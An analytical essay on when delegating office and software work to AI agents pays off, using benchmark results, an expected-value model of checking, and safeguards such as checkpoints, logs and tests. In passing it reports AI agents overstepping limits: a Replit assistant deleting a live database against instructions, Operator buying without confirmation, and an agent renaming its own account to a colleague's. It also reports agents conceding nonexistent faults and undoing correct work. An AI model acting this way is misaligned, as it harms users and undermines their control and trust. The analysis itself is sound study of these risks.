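*ProdPilot* (2026) tested a system that helps AI agents get software ready for public release. On 16 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 received ten repair jobs between them, such as moving a database query into a separate module. Each agent was told which rule the project had broken but not what to write, and an automatic checker decided whether the repair had worked. All ten repairs succeeded at the first attempt and broke no rule that had previously been satisfied, and the agents' reports matched the checker every time. But ten successes in a row would still be fairly likely with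 a true success rate well below 100%, and would happen about 5% of the time even at 74%. The paper claims that the method works but makes no claim about how often.

Results for spreadsheet work are very different. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* lists results for MBABench 2.0, a set of 101 tasks that involve building a financial model in a spreadsheet. GPT-6 Astra passed 15.8% and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 7.9%. Snorkel sells AI data and evaluation services and, as the title indicates, collects tests that current models fail, so these rates don't represent office work in general. Still, a recent model can fail most tasks of a kind that people might well delegate.

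Two studies of office files are closer to DELEGATE-52. *DocOps* (2026) found that performance declined substantially when agents had to keep track of more earlier steps or preserve more of a document's structure. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026) reports how three systems did on each of 50 tasks it classes as easy. On the first four, OpenAI's Codex scored 90 out of 100 but failed the strict check, while WorkBuddy and Doubao passed. On tasks 26, 28 and 29, Doubao scored only 10 and the others passed. If a task is easy for one system and not for another, a single difficulty rating can't predict both results.

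### When delegation pays

Suppose a successful job is worth V to the user, compared with doing it some other way, and a failure that nobody notices costs L. If the model succeeds with probability p, unchecked delegation is worth

pV − (1 − p)L

on average. This is positive when

p > L / (V + L).

With V = 10 and L = 90, the model must succeed more than 90% of the time. If L drops to 10, the threshold falls to 50%. If L rises to 990, the threshold is 99%, and few users have enough data to confirm that a model exceeds it.

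Now suppose the user checks every result at a cost of c and catches a share d of the failures. A failure that is caught brings no gain but does no damage. Delegation is then worth

pV − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − c,

which is positive when

p > ((1 − d)L + c) / (V + (1 − d)L).

If a check costs 2 and catches 80% of failures, the required success rate drops from 90% to 20/28, or 71%.

| Success rate | Average value, unchecked | Average value, checked |
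|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 95% | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| 90% | 0 | 5.2 |
| 80% | −10.0 | 2.4 |
| 70% | −20.0 | −0.4 |

Checking is worthwhile when the expected loss it prevents exceeds the cost of the check, or (1 − p)dL > c. Here, that requires a failure rate above 2.8%. If checking costs as much as the job is worth, for example because the user has to redo all the calculations, delegation cannot produce a net gain.

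Gemini 3.1 Pro's results in DELEGATE-52 roughly illustrate this, if a run counts as successful when no round trip has cost 10 points or more, and if V and L don't change with the number of edits. The success rate was 93.5% after two edits and 86.8% after four, so with a threshold of 90% the user should delegate no more than two edits without a check. With a check at the end, the threshold of 71% allows ten edits (73.4%) but not twelve (67.9%). These rates are averages over 52 domains. A user with Python files could delegate many more edits, and one with earnings statements should probably delegate fewer. Losses under 10 points can also matter, since one wrong figure may make a tax return a failure.

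The rule uses a single number for L, but some failures do far more harm than others. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%. They mention a Replit assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. When an agent could do this kind of damage, L has to be an average that includes the rare disasters, and a user who has never seen one will probably set it too low.

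### Failures that users can recognize

In the calculation so far, every job has the same chance of failing. If users can tell which jobs are risky, they can delegate the rest. The patchy model (wrong about the same 100 questions every time) and the erratic one (a 10% risk on every question) both succeed 90% of the time. With V = 10 and L = 90, delegating everything unchecked gains nothing on average with either model. A user who doesn't delegate the 100 questions the patchy model gets wrong gains 10 on each of the other 900, or 9 per question overall. With the erratic model, the best option is to check every answer, which gains 5.2 per question.

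Most warning signs fall between these extremes. Suppose a sign flags 20% of jobs, and the model fails on 40% of the flagged jobs but only 2.5% of the others. The model still fails on 10% of all jobs. The flagged jobs aren't worth delegating even with a check, and the others are safe enough to leave unchecked. The user gains 7.5 on each unflagged job, which averages 6.0 across all jobs.

A weaker sign may be informative without changing any decision. Suppose it flags 60% of the jobs that will fail but also 40% of those that will succeed. The model then fails on 14% of flagged jobs and 7% of the others. Both rates are above 2.8%, so the user should check every job, and both are low enough that delegating with checks is worthwhile.

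| Warning sign | AUROC | Best policy | Average gain per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | Check everything | 5.2 |
| Weak | 0.60 | Check everything | 5.2 |
| Strong | 0.83 | Keep flagged jobs, leave the rest unchecked | 6.0 |
| Perfect | 1.00 | Keep flagged jobs, leave the rest unchecked | 9.0 |

The software agents that forecast their own success mostly had an AUROC between 0.5 and 0.65, about the same as the weak sign. With these costs, handing back the cases where such an agent says it is unsure would therefore achieve little. It might help with other costs, because a weak sign is useful when the failure rates with and without it fall on opposite sides of the threshold for handing a case back.

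The type of document is often a more useful sign. In DELEGATE-52, nearly every model did well on Python and badly in some other domains. Users know both the type and the length before they start. If they record the outcomes of delegated jobs by type and length, they can use that record to decide which jobs to delegate, without relying on the agent's confidence. The record needs updating when the model changes.

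### Checkpoints, records and tests

A checkpoint saves the current version and lets someone inspect it before work continues. It suits the pattern of losses in DELEGATE-52, because a user who catches the one disastrous round trip can return to the version before it and lose little. Several participants in the Hacker News discussion recommend checking a "diff", a list of the lines that changed. This works well for a correction to one paragraph, but splitting a ledger by category moves nearly every line, so the diff is as long as the document. For the ledger, it is quicker to compare the number of transactions and the total amount before and after the split. This catches lost entries and many wrong amounts, but misses a payment recorded under the wrong name.

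Restoring a saved version helps only if the next attempt goes differently. In the 95 failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35. In 56, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again, so the user also has to correct the plan or add information. According to a language model that annotated the runs for the study, independent reviewers who read the overlooked evidence, and written conditions for success fixed before work begins, would have helped in most of the failures. The study did not test these safeguards.

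Some actions can't be undone by returning to an earlier version. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for a file location. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns for an answer. Restoring the agent's memory would have left the account with the wrong name. In some current systems, a restored agent may repeat a payment it has already made. Agents can prepare payments, deletions and messages as drafts that a person approves. This keeps L low and adds only a few checks, because such actions are often rare. In the Alex Turner run, only 2 of the agent's 98 actions changed anything outside the agent. But the approval step has to work. Rabanser and colleagues mention a purchase that OpenAI's Operator agent made without the user's confirmation.

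A log that the agent can add to but not rewrite makes it easier to recover from errors. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) examined an agent that made a series of bookings while a separate program recorded which ones were done. The researchers deliberately introduced errors into that record. When the only error was a step wrongly marked as done, all 12 runs failed, usually because the agent followed the record and skipped the booking. Rebuilding the record from the log of accepted bookings would have restored the correct instruction in 409 of 417 affected decisions. The researchers calculated this afterwards from stored runs, so it shows that the log held the necessary information but doesn't show that an agent would have used it. The log also couldn't restore lost information about which bookings depended on others.

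Once someone has written automatic tests, they are the easiest way to catch errors, since c is close to zero. They also let the agent repair its own work, as software agents usually did after a first mistake. But tests miss problems they don't cover. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) gives examples of code repairs that passed all the tests but changed far more than the bug required, and some added new behaviour. Adding one sentence to the instruction, telling the models to preserve the rest of the code, reduced these changes and made the open models' repairs correct more often.

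Most documents have no tests written for them, and general-purpose substitutes are weak. Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare original and reconstructed documents and rate how well the content matched. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the scores from specialized programs, which fell to 0.47 when the two documents were of similar length. Measures of overlapping text did slightly worse. GPT-5.4 could see the original, so a reviewer who sees only the edited version would presumably catch even fewer errors. Users who often delegate the same kind of document, such as a monthly ledger, may benefit from having a specialized check written that they can reuse.

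False alarms from a check can also lead agents to damage correct work, because agents tend to act on criticism even when it is wrong. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that had done a job correctly and were then told that something was wrong. In one task, a company had correctly moved its system logs to a new server because the old one no longer accepted data. When told that the new server was losing some logs, MiniMax-M2.7 switched everything back to the old server. Overall, this model admitted a nonexistent fault and damaged its correct work in 45% of cases, and the newer MiniMax-M3 did so in 28%.

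Suppose 90% of delegated jobs succeed, but a check wrongly rejects 20% of the correct results. If the user discards those results, the average value of checked delegation falls from 5.2 to 3.4. If the user instead sends the complaint to an agent without confirming it, and the agent breaks correct work in 45% of such cases, 8% of all jobs turn from successes into failures, which a second check has to catch. A user who confirms the fault before asking for a repair avoids most of this damage.
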